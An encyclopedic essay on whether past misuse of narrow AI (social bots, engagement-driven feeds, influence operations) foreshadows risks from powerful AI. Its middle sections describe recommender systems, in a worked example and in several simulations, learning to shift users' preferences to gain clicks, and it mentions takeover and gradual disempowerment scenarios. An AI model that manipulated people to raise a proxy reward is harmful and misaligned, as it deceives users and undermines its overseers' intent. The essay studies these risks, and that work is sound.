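# Past misuse of narrow AI for disinformation, manipulation and profit as a guide to the risks of powerful AI

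## What narrow AI is, how it has been misused, and what a precedent can show

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI), also called weak AI, is software built for one kind of task, such as ranking posts, recognising faces or playing Go. During the 2010s, governments, companies and private operators used it on social media to run fake accounts, target political advertisements and order feeds to hold people's attention. Many writers on AI risk treat that decade as a precedent, reasoning that if crude systems did so much damage, far more capable ones will do more. Others answer that the damage was smaller than people believe, or that a powerful system would be dangerous for reasons that feeds and fake accounts cannot illustrate.

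### Basic terms

The word "narrow" describes the range of tasks an AI system can do, not how well it does them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the best human players at Go but can do nothing else, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives it as an example of a narrow system at virtuoso level. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a person usually has to reprogram a narrow system when its task or setting changes slightly, and until very recently every AI system in practical use was narrow. Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a model with strong biological capabilities, which could help an ill-intentioned expert develop a weapon even if it were mediocre at everything else.

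Powerful AI is a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work and can act on its own, for example by running a research department without supervision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sets its own threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Language models, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, lie between narrow and powerful AI. They are trained on text and can write, converse and, in recent versions, carry out tasks.

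A social bot is a social media account that is run by software but passes as a person. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) described bots that filled their profiles with material from the web and posted at the hours a person would. Operators often use such accounts in influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Disinformation is false or misleading material spread on purpose, such as the false report of an attack on the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013. An influence operation need not involve disinformation. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines such operations by their covert or deceptive character, whether or not the message is true. For example, a foreign agency that poses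 as an American veteran and posts only accurate news stories is still running an influence operation.

Manipulation means influencing people in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement, whether or not what they are told is false. A companion app that made its users feel guilty for logging off would be manipulating them even if it told them nothing false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which honest argument leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

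A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, as TikTok's feed does. Companies commonly train these systems to raise engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Engagement is the standard example of a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system is trained to raise in place of what people want. A company can count clicks more easily than it can tell whether users found their time on the site worthwhile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as reported in Quanta Magazine (2020), holds that more careful specification will not close the gap between the objective and what people want, because nobody can list and correctly weight every goal and exception in advance.

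### Deception, profit and side effects

Accounts of the 2010s often conflate three kinds of case that differ in who controls the system and whether anyone wanted the harm.

In cases of deception, outsiders use software to fool a platform's users. Ferrara and colleagues report that during the 2010 US midterm elections, bot operators supported some candidates, smeared their opponents and sent thousands of tweets linking to websites with fake news.

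When narrow AI is misused for profit, the system's owner is the one misusing it. A social media company, for example, sells its users' attention to advertisers and trains its recommender system to capture more of it. If the feed harms some users, the company accepts that harm for the sake of profit.

A side effect is damage that neither the owner nor the users wanted or foresaw. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, describes a hypothetical email assistant that suggests replies, explains each one privately to the user, and learns from how often people press send. Users accept more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous about the other person, so the assistant learns to give more warnings, though nobody at the company wrote a rule telling it to. Over some years, a large part of the population becomes distrustful and quick to take offence.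 The company might have found the problem early by surveying users about how they felt, since this would have measured something other than use.

Critch and Russell sort harms by whether one group is accountable for the technology, and whether that group expected a major effect on society, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, or acted for a state. Deception corresponds roughly to their categories of criminal and state weaponization, profit to "willful indifference", and side effects to outcomes "worse than expected". In this scheme, the difference between profit and side effect is what the company knew and when. A feed can move from side effect to profit without any change in its code, once staff report the damage and managers decide to carry on.

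In practice, these kinds of misuse also reinforce each other. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) describes how one operator with many accounts can deceive readers and manipulate engagement-based ranking. The burst of activity looks like popularity, so the recommender system shows the post to real people. A rumour that began as deception may then spread because the system optimises a proxy objective that a company chose for profit.

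Cases of deception, side effects and profit are still worth separating because they bear on different fears about powerful AI. Deception is evidence about misuse, which is harm that a person or company causes by using an AI system for their own ends. Side effects are evidence about misalignment, which is harm that arises because a system pursues something its makers or users did not intend. Profit cases are also misuse, but they are mainly useful for showing whether owners repair a lucrative system at their own expense.

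Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment more strictly. Misuse is a user's deliberate act against the developer's wishes, which excludes a company running its own feed for gain. Misalignment requires the system to knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent, although they define "knowingly" very broadly. They would probably class a feed that harmed its users by accident as a mistake, or as a structural risk, meaning harm from incentives and interactions where no single agent is at fault. Both categories are outside the scope of their plan, so much of the social media record concerns harms that a leading laboratory's plan for powerful AI does not cover.

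### Four inferences from one record

Researchers in this field often argue from precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed a small but growing literature that draws lessons from nuclear history, sometimes from a particular moment such as the early warnings of atomic scientists. The record of narrow AI looks like a closer precedent, since the technology is related and some of the companies are the same. Google and Meta rank feeds and also build language models. The record might support the inference that people will misuse a technology or that a certain mechanism causes harm, or it might indicate how large the harm is or how fast society corrects it. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others, as one small episode shows.

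In 2014 a coordinated campaign of social bots made it look as though people were having a sustained discussion about Cynk, an obscure technology company. Automatic trading programs detected the activity and began trading heavily in the shares. The price rose 200-fold, valuing the company at $5 billion. Ferrara and colleagues write that investors had already lost money by the time analysts recognised the scheme and trading stopped.

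This is good evidence that people will misuse a technology. The tools were cheap and the gain was obvious. The inference rests on human motives, which do not change when the software improves, so it carries over to powerful AI better than the other three. However, it does not account for differences in access. Almost anyone could run a bot in 2014, whereas a company can keep a dangerous model behind monitoring and access restrictions, and Shah and colleagues rely heavily on such barriers.

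In the 2014 Cynk case, trading programs treated fake popularity as information. Ferrara and colleagues point out that those programs could not check facts. A more capable program might check them, which would make the trick fail, but the same capability might equally be used to make better fakes. Knowing how the harm came about in 2014 does not tell us which effect would be stronger.

The scale of the harm is the hardest thing to establish from the record. Five billion dollars was the paper value of a nearly worthless company, not the amount investors lost. Harm is even harder to measure in political cases, where researchers typically count clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues call inadequate proxies for influence. Outsiders are then judging harm by engagement, the same measure that companies are accused of confusing with value. Investigators also see only the operations they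 catch, and intelligence agencies have a history of inflating their results for bureaucratic gain.

Anyone who extrapolates from the size of past harm has to explain why it was that size, because even a small, well-measured effect permits opposite forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues list limited resources, poor content and easy detection among the things that held back operations before language models. If those were the main limits, better AI removes them and the harm should grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions other limits: putting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and people have more reason to resist changing their beliefs in real settings than in a laboratory. Better AI would change much less if these mattered most.

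Some harms are corrected much faster than others. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but people were able to step in and reverse the damage. A rumour can last far longer. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. The Soviet campaign used no AI, which suggests that the speed of correction depends more on the type of harm than on the tool. Wrong prices are visible at once, so they can be corrected sooner than false beliefs, which may never be noticed.

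Critch and Russell warn that reversing harm might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and pervasive. Shah and colleagues go further, arguing that people cannot wait to see the first case of a severe harm before deciding what to do about it. If they are right, a long history of successful repairs is less reassuring than it seems, because it can only include harms that left people able to repair them.

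Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the same decade as evidence. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects sceptical arguments that past patterns of innovation will repeat with AI and that earlier remedies will work again. It replies that technology has caused problems before and that more capable technology will probably cause bigger ones. The past harms cited in this reply are compatible with the past remedies cited by the sceptics.

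### Language models as a partial test

People first made the argument from precedent when AI was weak, and for years nobody could check it because the systems it was about did not yet exist. People can now check part of its prediction, because language models are far more capable than the bots of the 2010s and hundreds of millions of people use them.

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues set out how machine-written text might change propaganda, drawing on an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists. Cheap text might attract more propagandists and favour firms that work for hire. Campaigns would be easier to enlarge, testing a message across several platforms would cost less, and chatbots might persuade people one to one. Operators with a poor command of their target's language or culture would write more credible messages. Investigators, who often caught campaigns by their copied-and-pasted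 text, would lose that clue. The paper presents these as possibilities, but most are definite enough to compare with what happened.

The comparison is hard to interpret because one forecast was that campaigns would become harder to discover. A shortage of discovered campaigns is therefore consistent with language models having made little difference or a great deal. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that host the models. Russian operatives whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 had been using ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. An operator who downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, leaves those companies no such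 evidence. The comparison also may not apply to powerful AI, since a forecast that was right about a system that drafts comments on request might be wrong about one that plans and runs a campaign by itself, or the reverse.

### Chronology

- 2010: Social bots appear in the US midterm elections.
- 2014: The Cynk episode. Researchers release *Bot or Not?*, the first public tool for detecting bots on Twitter.
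- 2016: Russia's Internet Research Agency runs fake accounts around the US presidential election.
- 2018: The Cambridge Analytica scandal breaks, over Facebook data and political advertising.
- 2021: Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, makes internal research on the company's products public.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2024: OpenAI reports on covert operations that used its models, among them the Russian campaign Doppelganger, as the Hungarian news site in Portfolio's *Kiderült* (2024) relates.
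- August 2025: Two Vanderbilt professors publicise documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, one of several disclosures that The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reviews.
- June 2026: OpenAI describes a campaign of likely Chinese origin about American data centres, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.
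- September 2026: The AI company Anthropic covers influence operations and fraud in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).
- October 2026: OpenAI publishes *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operation in it is the first that the company has placed in Category 5, the second-highest level on a scale of impact, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.
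- November 2026: The United States holds its first midterm elections since the release of ChatGPT.

### The main positions

Some writers hold that the harms of narrow AI foreshadow greater ones from powerful AI. The best known is Russell, whom Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us* as saying that feed algorithms are not particularly intelligent and yet influence billions of people. Others hold that the fears have exceeded the harm. *Misinformation reloaded?* argues this about generative AI and misinformation, and Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue it about the 2024 elections. Another objection is that nothing in the history of bots and feeds resembles losing control of a powerful system, so that history is the wrong place to look for evidence about loss of control. Some of those who care most about present systems want their harms treated as a problem in its own right,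 whatever happens with powerful AI.

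## The argument that past harms foreshadow greater ones

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell bases his version of this argument on a side effect of ranking posts for clicks. Nobody at the social media company wants to change anyone's politics, but the ranking algorithm learns to do so because it brings more clicks. His argument has the following steps.

1. A social media company trains its feed to maximise clicks.
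2. A feed gets more clicks from users whose choices it can predict, and people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict.
3. What a feed shows people can change what they want to see.
4. The feed can therefore get more clicks by making its users more predictable, and it learns to do so.
5. Feeds have already done this, and have badly damaged democratic politics, although they are not very intelligent.
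6. A more intelligent system with a similarly flawed objective would change people more effectively and do more harm.

Russell leaves the third step implicit. In the passage Murray quotes, Russell writes that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than the obvious one of showing people what they already like. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

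"Predictable" here has to mean that the feed can reliably find something the user will click. A user who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable, but is worth nothing to the company.

The first four steps describe what a certain kind of training would produce, so researchers can test them with arithmetic and simulation. Only evidence from real users could show that feeds changed people and damaged politics, and the last step is a forecast.

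### A worked example

Suppose a feed shows a user ten political items, one at a time, and can choose a moderate or an extreme one each time. He clicks moderate items 50% of the time. He clicks the first three extreme items 30% of the time and later ones 80% of the time, because the first three have changed his taste. Showing him only moderate items yields 10 × 0.5 = 5 expected clicks, while showing him only extreme items yields 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5.

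A system that looks one step ahead compares a 50% chance of a click with a 30% chance and shows the moderate item. It does the same in every later round, so it never reaches the point where extreme items get more clicks. A system that plans over all ten rounds shows extreme items from the start, though its objective does not mention politics. It gives up 0.2 expected clicks in each of the first three rounds, gains 0.3 in each of the other seven, and finishes 1.5 clicks ahead.

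Fairly small changes to the numbers remove the advantage:

| Change to the example | Always moderate | Always extreme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Extreme items leave his taste as it was | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| They change it, but he then clicks them only 55% of the time | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| The system counts only five rounds | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The system finds better moderate items, which he clicks 70% of the time | 7.0 | 6.5 |

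The argument therefore holds only if several conditions are all met. Exposure has to change people, and the changed user has to click a good deal more than before (at least 59% of the time in this example). The system also has to count clicks at least six rounds ahead in this example. Planning systems usually give later rewards less weight, and if each click counted for less than about three-quarters as much as one in the round before, switching would not increase the weighted total. Finally, the system has to discover the strategy, which is difficult because the first three rounds look like failures.

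The last row of the table complicates Russell's forecast. A more capable feed would presumably be better at changing people, but it would also be better at finding things they already like, which would weaken the incentive to change them. Which effect would be larger is an open question.

A user can also become more extreme without any planning by the system. Suppose he clicks extreme items 60% of the time from the start. The one-step system then shows him extreme items in every round and his taste changes, but the system does not select the items to change it. Evidence that a feed made people more extreme would therefore establish the harm but not Russell's mechanism. This matters for the forecast because only a planning system would accept losses now in order to change someone.

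### Whether real feeds plan ahead

Some readers of Russell accept that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences to make them more predictable, but doubt that existing feeds do. They argue that changing what people want is hard, so the gain from it would be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like, and too small to detect amid random variation in clicks. A feed can also make someone more predictable without changing his preferences. If it introduces him to a video channel he enjoys, he will probably watch the channel's other videos, but only because he now knows about the channel. These readers think Russell presents as fact a claim that still needs evidence.

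One reply is that Facebook has used reinforcement learning on its users. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, so this kind of training could find the switch in the worked example. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe how the company used it to decide whether to send or drop each push notification. The previous system predicted how likely a person was to click and filtered notifications by a score, which missed any value that appeared long after the decision. The new one estimated the long-term value of sending and of dropping, and sent the notification if the difference was large enough. It was rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalised for each notification sent. Facebook retrained it daily on the behaviour of people exposed to it, and saw a significant rise in activity.

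*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains why notifications suit this method. If a user's present state doesn't help predict their next one, planning ahead works no better than a simple score. Facebook's gain therefore suggests that its decisions had delayed effects worth planning for.

That rebuts the claim that such systems are only hypothetical, but it shows little else. Gauci and colleagues measured activity, not preferences, and a person may open an app more often because its notifications are better timed. The system also controlled whether people got a notification, not which political posts they saw.

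Feeds seem to work mostly in the short-sighted way. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), which follows the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan here, most social media recommender systems rank a post by how similar users engaged with similar posts, which amounts to predicting the next click. But in 2022 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, whose simulation is discussed below, described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, citing work by YouTube and Meta. The objection is therefore stronger against Russell's claim about the 2010s than as a prediction about later feeds.

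### Simulations of the incentive

In a simulation, unlike on a real platform, researchers know each user's preferences and can see whether a system learns to change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that making a system short-sighted protects less than the worked example suggests. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and "hidden" if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist. For the one-step feed, the incentive to show extreme items is present but hidden. They worry that an apparently harmless change in training could lead the system to act on it.

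They tested this with a simple game in which a learner can cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point immediately but loses it a full point in the next round. They set the learner to count only the current round, so it ought to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added an outer loop, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, learners often gave up immediate points for the sake of later rounds by cooperating, although the reward had not changed.

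A company could create such a loop by accident. Suppose it ran many short-sighted feeds side by side for ten rounds and kept whichever got the most clicks. If one happened to show extreme items from the start, it would score 6.5 against the others' 5, and the company would keep it. The selection would have the same result as planning, even though nobody had built a system that plans.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. The outer loop made its predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did, but only among learners whose accuracy exceeded 60%. Below that level, it changed them less. The result gives some support to the forecast that more capable systems would change people more, but the researchers had designed the environment so that showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic.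 The 60% threshold is specific to that environment and can't be used to judge whether real systems are accurate enough to have this effect.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes planned changes to a user's preferences from accidental ones. Tampering is "learnable" if a system can raise its reward by influencing a user's opinions. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it would recommend something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. By this test, a short-sighted feed that shows extreme items because the user already likes them is not tampering.

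Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. One strongly left-wing user, for example, began by clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes a user more partisan, an effect that some studies of real social media users have found. The strategy the system learned for left-wing users had three phases:

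- For roughly the first quarter, it mostly tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles.
- In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which pushed them further left.
- In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

The system did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists did not react to opposing articles in this way, and the system simply gave them what they preferred.

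A much cruder system earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first ten rounds and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy when a gentler one would have done almost as well. But tampering also gained the system little, so a less thorough learner might have missed it. They chose a simple algorithm that provably converges on the best strategy, and the deep-learning versions used in industry have no such guarantee.

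The most detailed simulation is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell wrote with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. They compared a long-horizon recommender with a short-sighted one. The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Judged by the users' original preferences, the same recommendations scored −0.08 and 1.99 respectively. The extra engagement came from users whose tastes had changed, and by their earlier standards they were worse off. The short-sighted recommender changed users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

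They also trained a version with a penalty for moving preferences away from where they started or from where they would have drifted under random recommendations. It scored 6.21 when judged by the original preferences, a large improvement, but its engagement fell to 5.28. That is about 30% below the unpenalised planner and lower than even the short-sighted system, though the paper calls the drop slight. If a similar drop occurred on a real platform, the company would have to give up a lot of activity to protect users from a change that few of them would notice.

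Carroll and colleagues are careful not to overstate their findings. They chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate existed and a planning system would act on it, and they write that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Three years earlier, Russell had treated that influence as established in *Human Compatible*. The simulations make his mechanism credible for systems that plan, and for short-sighted systems that a company selects by long-term results. They cannot show whether it explains what happened in the 2010s. The relevant evidence for that is experiments on real feeds.

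### The argument from business incentives

In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, made a version of the argument that does not depend on what the software learned. According to the summary *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, they see social media as humanity's "first contact with AI", in which the seemingly innocuous aim of maximising engagement had huge unintended consequences. The second contact is with generative AI, which creates material instead of only selecting it. Harris and Raskin blame a race between companies and expect intimacy with AI systems to be a turning point in the technology's social effects. The summary calls the talk valuable but criticises it for discussing the race without addressing the political economy of the technology sector.

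In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give a fuller account of that economy, naming five features that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Advertising made platforms put engagement first and collect data on their users to target the ads. Lock-in then let the companies treat users badly without losing them.

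Chatbots could make several of these harms worse. People have learned to scroll past advertisements in search results, but if a chatbot recommends a toaster, they cannot easily tell whether the toaster is good or the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. A personal assistant also needs far more information about its user than a search engine does. This makes it a better source of data and harder to leave, because anyone who switches has to start again with an assistant that has none of that information.

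This version is easier to support than Russell's because it requires only that companies face similar incentives and respond to them in similar ways, which is plausible when some of the companies are the same. It is weaker as a guide to how much harm would follow. Schneier and Sanders themselves note that researchers have struggled to show when online advertising works, and that Uber and Procter & Gamble cut their digital advertising by hundreds of millions of dollars and reported no effect on sales. If targeted advertisements persuade so few people, companies may have a strong commercial motive to manipulate people but little success in doing so. Schneier and Sanders could reply that surveillance and lock-in do harm even when the advertising fails.

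The argument also depends on how AI companies make money. A company that sells advertising gains when people keep talking to its chatbot, while one that charges for completed work gains little from longer conversations but still benefits when customers find it hard to switch. Schneier and Sanders think the outcome is open, since governments can restrict advertising, require companies to let users move their data, enforce antitrust law, or build public AI systems. They treat the precedent mainly as a warning to regulate early.

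### The argument from accumulation

Russell, Harris and Schneier all treat social media as a smaller example of something worse to come. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggests instead that the harms of present systems could become part of the later catastrophe. The paper contrasts two hypotheses. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

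She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful manipulation leaves people more vulnerable to the next. Attackers exploit networked household devices, governments watch their citizens more closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The danger to civilisation comes from the interaction of these problems rather than from any one of them, much as the failure of one power station can overload others and bring down a grid.

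The scenario is a thought experiment that depends on damage accumulating, which would not happen if people recovered from each disruption before the next. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries within a worsening trend, so a single repaired harm does not refute her hypothesis. A long run of repaired harms would count against it but would do little to weaken Russell's, because a sufficiently powerful system might cause harm that nobody could repair.

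*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason why societies might not keep recovering from such harms. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs human followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. As AI replaces people in these roles, that protection weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

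They cite Russell for the claim that where society already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Their example is social media, where recommendation algorithms and constant testing have made content more addictive. They also observe that society has "slowly and painfully" become aware of propaganda bots, online radicalisation and the dangers of social media feeds. They call this awareness cultural "antibodies", and fear that more capable AI will produce subtler versions of each problem faster than people can learn to recognise them.

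The antibodies are evidence for both sides, since they show that people do adapt but also that adapting took many years. The record provides little evidence about the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns what happens once people are no longer needed. The feeds of the 2010s could distort human culture, but they still depended on it because they ranked posts that people had written for other people to read. If the theory is right, social media is a poor guide to how bad things could get, because the main safeguard, the need for people, was still in place.

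*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both of these gradual accounts and points out that they both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Slower progress would give people more time to develop the antibodies.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) relies more directly on the historical record, calling social media algorithms the "nearest empirical precedent" for the loss of human control over culture. Sahoo writes that fairly primitive systems radicalised political debate, shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions within about a decade. He cites two works on media and algorithms for this, but both were published in 2014, too early to measure how feeds affected elections and institutions in the following years. The paper therefore assumes those effects, which are the most disputed part of the precedent.

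He also argues that cultural loss is hard to notice. People know when they lose a job, but if AI changes what they value, they may feel that they have simply changed their minds. This would explain why many users do not feel manipulated, but it is also possible that they are not being manipulated. Sahoo therefore proposes an index that does not depend on complaints. One component is the share of decisions about what people see that humans make or meaningfully oversee, with more weight for channels that reach more people. A large automated feed would score close to zero on this component even if it had never changed anyone's mind.

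## The argument that fears have outrun the harm

Another group of writers disputes Sahoo's assumption that primitive systems shifted elections within a decade. They accept that people misused narrow AI and will misuse better systems, but doubt that the misuse changed many minds. They argue that people overestimated the effects of bots and targeted advertising in the 2010s and are now making the same mistake about generative AI.

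Many people have voiced alarm about AI's role in disinformation. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* quotes Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, calling deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) of politicians "an atomic bomb". In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

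### Demand, quality and reach

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier respond to fears that generative AI will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits the spread of falsehood more than supply does. A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and people have limited attention. Extra stories would matter only if falsehoods were scarce or if many people wanted some they could not find, and neither seems to be true. The internet already holds far more false stories than people notice, most of them free, yet the average user reads very few. A small, very active group reads most of them, and its members differ from other users in their partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in their access to false stories. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every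 country but are more popular in corrupt ones.

This argument is strongest for political beliefs, where people look for stories that favour their side. It is weaker for fraud. People could buy Cynk shares in 2014, for example, without wanting a false rumour. Simon, Altay and Mercier do not deny such dangers, and complain that the fuss about misinformation draws attention away from scams and identity theft.

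The argument also takes demand as given, whereas Russell's central claim is that a feed can change what people want. If he is right, weak demand today offers little protection later. Simon, Altay and Mercier trace demand to partisanship and distrust, which have causes outside any feed. The two arguments therefore differ on how much exposure changes people's tastes, which is an empirical question.

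They point out that Photoshop has let people make convincing fakes for decades, yet fact-checkers still struggle more with crude edits and with real pictures taken out of context. A crude fake is enough for an audience that mainly wants support for its own side, and a polished one may look less authentic. AI can also improve reliable news. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall.

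A simple example shows where such figures come from. If 95 of every 100 news items a person reads are reliable, making those items 1% more convincing has the same total effect as making the other five 19% more convincing. If 99 are reliable, the one unreliable item would have to become 99% more convincing to match. But this calculation gives every item equal weight, and one well-timed fake might do more damage than many accurate reports can undo.

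Personalised messages must also reach the people they are meant for. Generative AI lowers the cost of writing a message, but it does not lower the price of advertising space or make readers more attentive. Campaigns also target their messages much less precisely than they could. Simon and Altay cite a report on the 2024 US elections from Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most campaign teams used AI for chores such as drafting emails and managing events. Many staff did not know how to do more with it.

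### What Simon and Altay revised

Simon and Altay published their review of generative AI and elections in July 2025, when they could look back on the 2024 elections. They kept their conclusion and extended it to future elections, but changed their reasoning in two places.

In 2023 they knew of no reason to expect AI to help misinformation vastly more than reliable news. In 2025 they assumed that producers of high-quality misinformation would gain proportionally more. A newspaper loses its readers' trust if it publishes AI errors, while a propagandist has little reputation to lose. They therefore accepted that AI helps misinformation more than reliable news, but not that the difference is anywhere near twentyfold. Their conclusion that fears have outrun the harm still holds, but it now depends more on the claim about demand.

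The other change concerns chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them. In 2023 a footnote set this possibility aside as "entirely speculative". The 2025 review gives it a full section and accepts that conversations with language models can change opinions in experiments. Simon and Altay still doubt that AI companions will sway voters, and compare them with romantic partners. Couples tend to agree about politics mainly because people choose partners who already share their views, and there is little evidence that partners change each other's minds. Simon and Altay see no reason to expect chatbots to be much more persuasive than partners.

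The comparison with a spouse is a good one for a single relationship, but a company or government that controlled a popular AI companion could push millions of users in the same direction. A shift too small to notice in a marriage might then decide a close election. Simon and Altay answer that all but the subtlest attempts would probably be discovered and cause a backlash, but the subtlest might still go unnoticed.

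They attribute the alarm partly to the "third-person effect", the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced than oneself. They also see a recurring cycle of panic about new technologies, which earlier included radio and Photoshop. Such panic can itself do harm, since voters who hear that AI can swing elections may stop trusting the results.

### GPT-2

The best-known case of a company acting on these fears came in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a coherent page of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. It called the decision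 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Opinion split at once. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2019), reported that people were generally amazed and concerned, but that academics in the field reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The digital rights group EFF warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

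OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some users discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. The company's partners found that misuse was feasible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence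 of misuse so far".

The monitoring covered only part of the threat, so the lack of visible misuse doesn't prove that this was a false alarm. Solaiman and colleagues say that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Outsiders also had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months. This is unlikely to explain the lack of visible misuse, though, because a group of students published a similar model before OpenAI released its full version.

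In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* also predicted that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and in November the company expected more misuse once the text became more reliable. By 2024 it was reporting covert operations that used its much stronger models. The fear of misuse was therefore correct but premature. Simon and Altay's scepticism concerns a separate question, which is how much harm the misuse did.

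### Defences downstream

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think withholding or restricting a model puts the main defence in the wrong place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but left people in control.

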